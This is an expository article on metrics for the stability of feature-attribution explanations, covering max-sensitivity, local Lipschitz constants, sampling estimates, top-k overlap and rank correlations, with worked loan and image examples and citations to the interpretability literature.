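# Metrics for the stability and sensitivity of attribution explanations

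## What is a stable explanation, and what goes into a stability score?

An attribution map is a set of importance scores, one for each feature of an input, that explains a machine-learning model's prediction for that input. The features may be the columns of a spreadsheet, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. An attribution method is a procedure for producing these maps. People use attribution methods to debug models, check what a classifier has learned from its training data, and give a doctor or loan officer some grounds for a decision. A stability metric measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same.

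Take an invented loan model with four features. Two applicants differ by a few pounds of income, and the model approves both with almost the same score. An attribution method returns these maps, where a positive number counts towards approval and a negative one against it:

| Feature | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Debt | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Years in current job | +0.20 | +0.40 |
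| Savings | +0.10 | +0.10 |

According to the attribution maps, income mattered most for A and years in the job mattered most for B. Anyone who knew how similar the two cases were would have expected the same explanation for both.

### Where the scores come from

Six attribution methods recur in this literature. The simplest is the plain gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the predicted class's score with respect to each feature. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) interpret each derivative as how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the class score.

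The gradient goes wrong where the model's output has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $\bar x$ that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say), averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

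$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar x + \alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the distance in the example is 2 and the integral is 1/2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the maps for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little. SmoothGrad can be combined with any other gradient-based method. Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, produces cleaner maps by computing a gradient but setting negative values to zero whenever the backward pass crosses a ReLU.

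LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), builds on the Shapley value of game theory, which adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in output when it is added. In practice SHAP approximates this average, since the number of orders is enormous.

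Each method depends on choices that users rarely see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists them: what "absent" means for SHAP, which baseline Integrated Gradients starts from, and which neighbourhood LIME samples. Different methods can therefore give different maps of the same prediction even when nobody has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5. This comparison measures disagreement between methods on the same input, whereas stability concerns how one method's explanations differ between two inputs.

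### The case for stability, and the constant map

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two arguments for wanting explanations to be stable. First, an explanation that is valid at a point should stay roughly constant nearby, whatever form it takes. Second, an explanation can serve as a simple stand-in for the model only if it holds over some neighbourhood.

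*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) illustrates the practical problem with a medical example. A classifier labels a pathology image malignant, and the attribution map marks one section of the image as the reason. A clinician then investigates that section, perhaps with a biopsy. If a visually indistinguishable image gets the same label but a map that marks a different section, the map is a poor guide to where to biopsy, even though the classifier's prediction didn't change.

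Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for two nearly identical inputs that an image classifier would score alike but explain differently. They found a slightly altered photograph of a bull mastiff that a person could hardly tell from the original. The network's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient maps for the two images were very different.

Smilkov and colleagues plausibly explain how this happens to gradients. Ordinary training does nothing to make a network's derivatives vary smoothly, and a ReLU network generally has kinks where the derivative jumps. They moved an image along a short line towards a noisy copy that looked identical, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly.

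The first objection to stability scores is that an explanation can be perfectly stable while ignoring the model. This happens if every loan applicant gets the map (1, 0, 0, 0), whatever the model does. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) notes that a constant map minimises its own metric, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map within a set distance of the input. The paper therefore reports max-sensitivity alongside infidelity, which measures how badly the map predicts changes in the model's output.

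The objection is complicated by the fact that a constant map is sometimes correct. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input, which is exactly how the model works. Both this map and a constant map that ignores the model get a perfect stability score.

The parameter-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) can distinguish maps that depend on a model's learned weights from maps that don't. It randomises the weights, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the maps from before and after. It uses the same similarity measures as stability studies, including rank correlation and structural similarity (an image-comparison score), but here high similarity counts against the attribution method, since a map that stays the same without the learned weights cannot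 have depended on them.

### Other properties with the same name

LIME and SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same input can return different attribution maps. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use "stability" to mean agreement between such runs. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset, estimated the spread of every feature's score, and looked for the longest sequence of top-ranked features whose score distributions are clearly separated.

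Variation between runs on the same input is a separate subject, but it can distort measurements of sensitivity to perturbations. Perturbing an input and rerunning LIME measures the effect of the perturbation plus the sampling noise. If the metric then divides by the size of the perturbation, the noise term grows without limit as the perturbation shrinks. More samples reduce the noise. On two of the four datasets that Conti and colleagues used, SHAP's scores were identical across runs to decimal precision. Any perturbation study of a random method ought to include a rerun on the unperturbed input as a check, which takes little compute.

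Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, hold the explanation fixed and watch the prediction. They turn the map into a selection $\alpha$ of important features, mask everything else, and then add up to $r$ further features at random. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction holds:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

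Here $x \odot \alpha$ is the masked input, $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is the set of selections that contain $\alpha$ and at most $r$ extra features, and $\cong$ means "gives the same prediction". They call this soft stability; hard stability is the special case $\tau_r = 1$. In their example, LIME selects parts of a photograph from which a vision model still outputs "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more parts changes the output to "coral reef". An attribution map could do badly on this test even if it hardly changes between neighbouring inputs.

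"Sensitivity" also has more than one meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for an axiom that a good method must satisfy, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Max-sensitivity, by contrast, is a quantity for which lower values are generally better.

### Four choices inside every score

Write $x$ for an input with $d$ features, $f(x)$ for the model's score for the predicted class, $\Phi(x)$ for the attribution map, and $x' = x + \delta$ for a neighbouring input. Three norms measure the size of a vector $v$:

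- $\|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|$, the l1 norm, adds up the absolute entries.
- $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$, the l2 norm, is ordinary straight-line length.
- $\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$, the l-infinity norm, is the largest absolute entry.

The two loan maps differ by (−0.20, 0, +0.20, 0), which has size 0.40 in l1, about 0.28 in l2 and 0.20 in l-infinity.

The same norms limit the change to the input. A perturbation budget $r$ allows any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le r$, so $r$ is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. For example, an l-infinity budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 at once. In a 224 by 224 colour image, such a change can have an l2 norm of up to about 3,100.

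With this notation a stability score has the general form

$$\mathrm{Score}(x) = \underset{x' \in N(x)}{\mathrm{agg}}\; D\big(\nu(\Phi(x)),\ \nu(\Phi(x'))\big)$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of neighbours, $\nu$ is the normalisation (any rescaling or removal of signs before the comparison), $D$ compares the two maps, and agg is a maximum or an average. Some metrics also divide $D$ by the size of the input change. The formula is only bookkeeping, but it makes plain how much an author has to settle before "this method is fragile" means anything.

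Ghorbani and colleagues count any image within an l-infinity budget as a neighbour if it keeps the predicted label. Keeping the label is a weak condition because, in a two-class problem, the model's confidence could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) therefore also requires the logit of the predicted class (the raw score before conversion to a probability) to stay close to its original value.

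Small continuous changes make no sense for categorical data or for whole-number fields such as a count of prior convictions. For COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead used nearby real cases from a test set of about 600 as the neighbours. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) likewise compares the SHAP values of similar inputs with the same label. Real neighbours are inputs that the model might actually receive, but they may be far enough apart that their explanations should differ.

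Normalising attribution maps before comparing them can change the stability score. Suppose a perturbation doubles every score in a map. The raw l2 distance between the two maps equals the l2 norm of the original map, but dividing each map by its sum of absolute scores brings the distance to zero. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and divide by the sum because they want to count only shifts in relative importance. Whether a doubled map has changed depends on whether the reader cares about the magnitudes or only about which features rank highest.

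Choosing a comparison measure involves a similar judgement. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a stability score that leaves the choice of distance open, and notes that l2 distance captures absolute drift, whereas cosine distance ignores the lengths of the maps and emphasises relative importance. Different measures can give very different results, as the loan maps show. Their cosine similarity is 0.87, which suggests mild drift, but their top-1 overlap is zero because their top-ranked features differ. Their Spearman correlation is 0.8 with signs and only 0.2 on absolute values, because debt ranks last when signs count but between the two features that swapped places when they don't.

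A stability score can also use either the worst case or the average. If 99 neighbours out of 100 shift the map by 0.01 and one shifts it by 0.90, the maximum is 0.90 and the mean is about 0.02. The maximum is the right choice for someone worried about tampering, and Ghorbani and colleagues raise the possibility of an adversary who steers a user's attention with an invisible change to the image. For scanner noise, the mean is probably closer to what a user will experience, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* accordingly averages over small, non-adversarial perturbations.

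In practice the two are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, computes both figures from the same set of random perturbations. It adds uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$, then reports the largest change as max-sensitivity and the mean change as average sensitivity. The largest change in a sample can't exceed the true maximum, and with thousands of features it may fall well below it, because random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would pick.

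## How do max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant work?

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in the map to the size of the input change that caused it. A simple inequality relates the two, but the same attribution method can still look very different under each metric, especially for plain gradients on ReLU networks.

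### The local Lipschitz constant

In calculus, a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola apply this idea to the attribution method, treating the map $\Phi(x)$ as the output. They reject a single constant for the whole input space, because there is no reason to expect very distant inputs to have similar explanations. Instead each input gets its own constant, which covers only the neighbours within a radius $r$:

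$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2}{\|x' - x\|_2}$$

(Strictly, this is a supremum, since the ratio may approach a value that no neighbour reaches.) The two loan maps are about 0.28 apart in l2. If the applicants are 0.02 apart, with income, debt and the other features on a common scale, the ratio for this pair is about 14. Applicant A's constant is then at least that large for any radius of 0.02 or more.

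For discrete inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the continuous neighbourhood with the members of a finite sample $X$, such as a test set:

$$\tilde L_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in X,\; 0 < \|x_i - x_j\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x_i) - \Phi(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

This version is easy to compute because it only requires checking every pair. They call it a weaker notion of stability, and it also depends on the sample. Adding inputs to the test set can raise the score but never lower it, and an input with no neighbour within $r$ has no score.

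No value of the constant is good or bad in itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe it as unitless and use it only to compare methods. That comparison makes sense only if the maps are on a common scale, because multiplying every importance score by ten multiplies the constant by ten. A plain gradient has units of output per unit of input, whereas Integrated Gradients scores have units of output, so their raw constants differ in scale regardless of how stable the methods are.

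A related constant can also serve as a training target. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) builds models of the form $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is a short list of concepts found in the input and $\theta(x)$ holds their importance scores. The goal is to have $\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$ near each input $x_0$, so $L$ limits how much the scores change relative to the concepts rather than the raw pixels. A training penalty encourages this by pushing the model to behave locally like a linear model with coefficients $\theta(x)$.

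### Seven methods under a worst-case search

Finding $L(x)$ for an existing method is a difficult optimisation problem. Many attribution methods aren't differentiable from end to end, so the search can't follow a gradient to the worst neighbour, and each neighbour tried requires a full run of the method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial point based on the results so far. They allowed 200 evaluations per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because those are slow. They set the radius to 0.1 and measured it in l-infinity for the continuous search because a box is easier to search than a ball.

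They tested LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer) and occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes). On a synthetic problem with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a two-layer neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points.

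For tabular data, they trained a random forest on each of several standard datasets, sampled 200 test points from each (the caption to the results gives 100) and searched around every point. They tested only LIME and SHAP, since the other methods need access to a network's gradients or activations. In the Boston housing data, they found pairs of extremely close inputs with considerably different explanations. For the COMPAS data, they used the finite-sample version with a logistic regression model and looked for the worst pair in the test set.

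Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested all seven methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They first added Gaussian noise to a digit. The predicted probability barely changed, but the maps varied considerably, and those of LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. They then ran the worst-case search on 100 test digits. Minor perturbations significantly affected every method, LIME most of all. They attribute LIME's result to its sparse maps, which give one score to a whole patch of pixels. The search took too much computation to run on more than a few full-size photographs, one of which was the bull mastiff.

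They conclude that most of the methods are not robust, and that methods which only query the model are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP can't explain the second finding, because a shorter search tends to find a smaller ratio, which would have made them look more stable. LIME's sampling noise might explain part of it, and the paper reports no reruns on unperturbed inputs to rule this out.

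### Max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and the inequality

Yeh and colleagues drop the division and keep the change itself:

$$\mathrm{MaxSens}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|$$

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a max-sensitivity of their own and add an average version. Their neighbourhood $N_r(x)$ contains only data points within $r$ of $x$ for which the model gives the same output, a condition that Yeh and colleagues don't impose. With $D$ as the distance between maps and $P_x$ as a probability distribution centred on $x$, average sensitivity is

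$$\mathrm{AvgSens}(x, r) = \int_{z \in N_r(x)} D\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz$$

If all the weight of $P_x$ falls inside the neighbourhood, this is an ordinary weighted mean.

A max-sensitivity of 0.3 at radius 0.1 means that no neighbour within 0.1 of the input moves the attribution map by more than 0.3. An average sensitivity of 0.05 at the same radius means that a randomly drawn neighbour moves the map by 0.05 on average. The Lipschitz constant is useful when the distance between inputs varies, as it does between loan applicants, because it limits how far the map can move at each distance. With a constant of 4, a neighbour at distance 0.01 can move the map by at most 0.04.

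To derive the inequality, take any non-zero change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le r$. Dividing by $\|\delta\|$ and multiplying by it again changes nothing:

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\| = \frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}\,\|\delta\| \;\le\; L(x)\, r$$

The fraction is at most $L(x)$ by definition, and $\|\delta\|$ is at most $r$. Since the right-hand side is the same for every $\delta$, the limit also holds for the neighbour that changes the map most. An average can't exceed a maximum either, so for the same neighbourhood and distance

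$$\mathrm{AvgSens}(x, r) \;\le\; \mathrm{MaxSens}(x, r) \;\le\; r\, L(x)$$

The derivation requires the budget and the denominator of $L$ to use the same norm, but published experiments don't always do this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched an l-infinity box but divided by l2 distance. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.1 in every pixel has l2 length $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. For their constants, the limit on max-sensitivity is therefore $2.8\,L(x)$ rather than $0.1\,L(x)$.

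### A slope that jumps from 1 to 2

The inequality doesn't work in reverse. A small max-sensitivity puts no ceiling on the Lipschitz constant, and gradients of ReLU networks show why.

The one-feature model $f(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has slope 1 below zero, where the ReLU unit is off, and slope 2 above zero, where it is on. The output is continuous, but the gradient map jumps at zero. For an input at $-t$ and a radius of 0.1, with $0 < t < 0.1$, neighbours left of zero have the same map as the input, and neighbours right of zero have a map that differs by 1. The ratio of map change to distance is largest for the shortest step that crosses zero, which has length $t$, so the local Lipschitz constant is $1/t$.

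| Distance $t$ from the jump | Lipschitz constant | Radius × constant | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity (uniform noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 |

As the step shrinks, the local Lipschitz constant grows without limit while max-sensitivity stays at 1. The constant is finite at each input away from the jump, but it has no upper bound across those inputs, and it is infinite at the jump itself. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer max-sensitivity, which is finite whenever the importance scores are bounded, because two maps with norms of at most $B$ can be at most $2B$ apart. The plain gradients of a ReLU network are bounded because the network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many different gradients.

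Yeh and colleagues also construct a continuous function of two features, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. At $(20, 11.9)$ the function's value is 16 and all the importance goes to $a$, while at $(20, 12.1)$ the value is 16.1 and all the importance goes to $b$. The two explanations are $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ apart and the inputs are 0.2 apart, which gives a ratio of about 7. Moving both points to within 0.01 of where the gradient switches raises the ratio to about 71, although the explanation changes in the same way.

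For such a gradient, the constant therefore largely measures how close the input lies to a jump. It is still useful because it helps distinguish gradual changes from jumps, which max-sensitivity doesn't do. The model $f(x) = 5x^2$ has gradient $10x$, which changes gradually, by up to 1 within a radius of 0.1 around any input. Its max-sensitivity is 1, the same as in the table, but its constant is 10. A step of 0.001 changes this model's map by only 0.01, whereas the same step can change the ReLU model's map by the full 1. This difference matters to a user who worries about tiny measurement errors.

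This problem does not arise if the model has no kinks. Yeh and colleagues get a finite bound for gradient maps by using softplus, $\log(1+e^v)$, a smooth function that closely resembles ReLU. For a single softplus unit with weight vector $w$, the gradient's Lipschitz constant is at most $\|w\|_2^2/4$, so max-sensitivity is at most $r\|w\|_2^2/4$. Both bounds grow with the weights because larger weights make the softplus bend more sharply.

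Attribution methods that use the model's outputs instead of its slopes can also avoid this problem. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that if the model has Lipschitz constant $L_f$, exact SHAP maps have a constant of at most $2 d^{1/p} L_f$, where $d$ is the number of features and $p$ the norm in use. The factor of 2 arises because each SHAP score averages differences between two outputs, and moving the input by some distance moves each output by at most $L_f$ times that distance. Combining the scores of $d$ features into one norm adds the factor $d^{1/p}$. The proof requires the model to be equally smooth on inputs with features removed. In the one-feature example, with zero standing for an absent feature, the SHAP score is $f(x)$ and its constant is at most 2, however close the input is to zero.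 The bound is loose when there are many features. With 784 pixels and the l2 norm, it is $56 L_f$.

The theorem gives no guarantee when the model's output jumps, as it does in the random forests that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained. A forest averages decision trees, so its output is a step function of its inputs. Exact SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output and the output with every feature absent, so when the output jumps, at least one score must jump too. The formula for $L(x)$ doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, so a search for the largest ratio will favour neighbours just across such a step. Some of the instability in those tabular results may therefore come from the forests rather than from SHAP.

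Khan and colleagues also propose a score that stays finite even with jumps. Astuteness is the probability that two inputs drawn from the data, no more than $r$ apart, have maps no further apart than $\lambda$ times the distance between them:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \Pr\big[\,\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\,\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a rate of change the user will accept, and higher astuteness is better. A pair of points on opposite sides of a jump counts as one failure whether its ratio is 100 or 100,000.

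### Estimating the maximum by sampling

A modern image model has far too many neighbours to check. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes random sampling as the typical way to estimate max-sensitivity. In the experiments of Yeh and colleagues it works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map of the original input and scale it to unit norm, so that methods with large scores don't look worse for that reason alone.
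2. Draw a random neighbour from the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1, which allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1.
3. Run the attribution method again on this neighbour and scale the new map in the same way.
4. Record the distance between the two maps.
5. Repeat for 50 neighbours and keep the largest distance.
6. Average the result over 50 inputs.

Taking the mean in step 5 gives average sensitivity without extra perturbations. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, calculate both values from the same 20 perturbations in a benchmark of 32 datasets.

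Sampling estimates max-sensitivity more reliably than it estimates the local Lipschitz constant. In the example with the jump, at $t = 0.001$, nearly half of all random neighbours lie across zero, so 50 draws are practically certain to find the true max-sensitivity of 1. To find the true Lipschitz constant of 1,000, a draw would have to land just across zero, so the largest ratio among 50 draws will usually be only a few hundred.

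Even for max-sensitivity the sampled figure is only a lower bound, which another draw can raise but never lower. Take the earlier case in which 1 per cent of the neighbours move the map by 0.90 and the rest move it by 0.01. The chance that $N$ draws all miss the bad region is $0.99^N$, which gives:

| Neighbours sampled | Chance of hitting the bad region | Expected sampled maximum | Expected sampled mean |
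|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The true maximum is 0.90 in every row. More samples make the mean less noisy but don't change its expected value. The expected maximum, however, depends heavily on the number of samples, which has nothing to do with the attribution method.

Software defaults differ enough that two papers can both report max-sensitivity at default settings and have values that shouldn't be compared. Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, draws 10 neighbours by default from an l-infinity ball of radius 0.02 and divides each change by the norm of the original map. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, draws 200. Its documented default is Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and so doesn't correspond to a perturbation budget. Quantus can also discard cases in which the perturbation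 changes the prediction, but doesn't by default.

Two max-sensitivity scores computed with the same sample count and radius may not be comparable if they use different norms. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) adopts the 50 samples and radius of 0.1 from Yeh and colleagues, but measures the change between maps in l-infinity, while Yeh and colleagues use l2 unless they state otherwise. If the scores of all 784 pixels in a digit image change by the same amount, the l2 norm of the change is 28 times the l-infinity norm.

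Gevaert and colleagues also point out that the metric's running time is the number of samples times the running time of the attribution method, which can be very long. Yeh and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 200 noisy copies per map. One input then needs 51 maps, or 10,200 gradient computations, and the metric is averaged over multiple inputs. A saved attribution map alone is not enough to compute max-sensitivity, because the method has to run again for every neighbour.

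With many features, extra samples may not bring the estimate much closer to the true maximum. Suppose one importance score for an MNIST digit shifts by the sum of the changes to all 784 pixels. The worst neighbour within a radius of 0.1 raises every pixel by 0.1 and shifts the score by 78.4. In a random neighbour, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The largest shift is typically about 3 among 10 draws, 4 among 50 and 5 among 200. Getting close to 78.4 requires an attack that searches for the worst direction, and ruling out a larger shift requires a mathematical certificate.

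## How do top-k overlap and rank correlation work?

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant measure how much the importance scores change. Many users see only a ranked list or a highlighted region, so a change in the scores matters to them only if it changes which features come first. Top-k overlap, Spearman correlation and Kendall correlation suit these users because they compare only the order of the features.

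Studies usually rank features by absolute score, so that a strong reason against a loan counts as much as a strong reason for it. Let $T_k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features of input $x$, and let $R_i$ and $R'_i$ be the ranks of feature $i$ before and after the perturbation. With $d$ features in total,

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

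Here $\rho$ is Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall correlation. $C$ counts the pairs of features that stand in the same order in both maps, and $D$ counts the pairs whose order has reversed. Overlap runs from 0 to 1. Both correlations run from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and unrelated orders score about 0. (These formulas assume no ties. Maps with many zeros need extra care.)

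The following invented loan maps have six features, with absolute scores:

| Feature | Original score | Original rank | Perturbed score | Perturbed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Years in current job | 0.15 | 3 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Savings | 0.10 | 4 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.06 | 5 | 0.08 | 5 |
| Number of credit cards | 0.04 | 6 | 0.06 | 6 |

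The two top-three sets share income and debt, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3. Four features moved by one place each, which gives a Spearman correlation of $1 - 24/210 = 0.89$. Of the 15 pairs, 13 kept their order and 2 reversed, which gives a Kendall correlation of $11/15 = 0.73$.

All three measures ignore magnitudes. If income's score had instead risen from 0.40 to 0.95, with the other five shrinking in proportion, every measure would have been 1. Top-k overlap also ignores order within the top $k$ and everything below rank $k$. At $k = 3$, for example, swapping income and debt doesn't change the overlap.

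Kendall correlation is lower than Spearman correlation here because swaps between neighbouring features lower it more. With six features, one such swap lowers Kendall correlation by 0.13 and Spearman correlation by 0.06. Spearman correlation squares the rank differences, so a few large rank changes affect it more than many small ones. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore uses Kendall correlation for individual explanations and Spearman correlation for overall trends.

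### Chance levels

A top-k overlap is hard to interpret without its chance level. If two maps rank $d$ features at random, each feature in the first map's top $k$ has a probability of $k/d$ of appearing in the second map's top $k$, so the expected overlap is $k/d$. For 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2 per cent, or 20 shared pixels. An overlap of 30 per cent is low for two images that look identical, but it is about 15 times the chance level.

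The overlap between two real maps may exceed $k/d$, the overlap expected by chance, even when the maps share nothing specific to the image. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so the important pixels of two unrelated photographs probably overlap more than random pixels would. The overlap between maps of different photographs would be a fairer baseline.

Comparing top-k overlap across datasets can be misleading because the chance levels can differ. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of ordinarily trained networks. The top-k overlap was 32 per cent on MNIST and 47 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 maps look more stable, but the overlap expected by chance was also higher, at 33 per cent compared with 13 per cent for MNIST. For MNIST,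 they used the top 100 of 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, they used the top 1,000, and must have ranked all 3,072 colour values (three for each of 1,024 pixels) separately, because two sets of 1,000 pixels out of 1,024 would share at least 976.

A simple correction rescales the overlap so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Overlap}_k - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

This gives 0.22 for MNIST and 0.21 for CIFAR-10, so the apparent advantage disappears. (The perturbation budgets also differed, so even the corrected figures don't compare the datasets on equal terms.)

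Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. An overlap of $o$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $o/(2-o)$, so an overlap of 2/3 becomes 0.50 and one of 0.30 becomes 0.18. Readers who confuse the two measures will misjudge how much the map changed.

### The choice of k

In the loan example, the overlap is 0 at $k=1$, 1 at $k=2$, 2/3 at $k=3$ and 1 from $k=4$ onwards. Depending on the choice of $k$, an author could report anything from total disagreement to total agreement between the same two maps. At $k=d$ the overlap is 1 for any attribution method.

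One remedy is to report scores across the full range of thresholds. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) cut attribution maps off at ten thresholds, from the top 1 per cent of the scores to all of them, and compared each result with the known location of the object. Scores based on overlap were moderately sensitive to the threshold, while a score based on the distance between shapes was much more sensitive. They recommend reporting how stable a result is across thresholds. Their experiments measured agreement with annotations rather than stability under perturbation, but the recommendation applies to both because both kinds of score depend on the same kind of cutoff.

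Another remedy is to combine several values of $k$ in one number. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses average overlap, the mean overlap across depths 1 to $k$, alongside the Jaccard index and a top-k version of Kendall correlation. For the loan maps, the average overlap down to rank 4 is 0.67. High-ranked features count for more because they are included at more depths. Rank-biased overlap is similar but explicitly gives less weight to greater depths.

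A third approach uses the map to determine $k$. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that takes the smallest set of features holding at least a chosen share of the total importance. At a share of 70 per cent, the rule selects three features from each loan map. At 64 per cent, it selects two from the original map, where the two highest scores add up to 0.65, and three from the perturbed map, where they add up to 0.62. The rule removes the need to guess $k$ but introduces a cutoff on the running total, which small changes can also cross.

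### Near-ties at the cutoff

If the features ranked $k$ and $k+1$ have almost equal scores, a trivial change can swap them, and the overlap falls as much as it would if a dominant feature had dropped to last place. The same paper by Conti, Daka and colleagues gives a bound for random explanations. Suppose two independent scores have means $\mu_i > \mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. Then

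$$\Pr(\Phi_i > \Phi_j) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}$$

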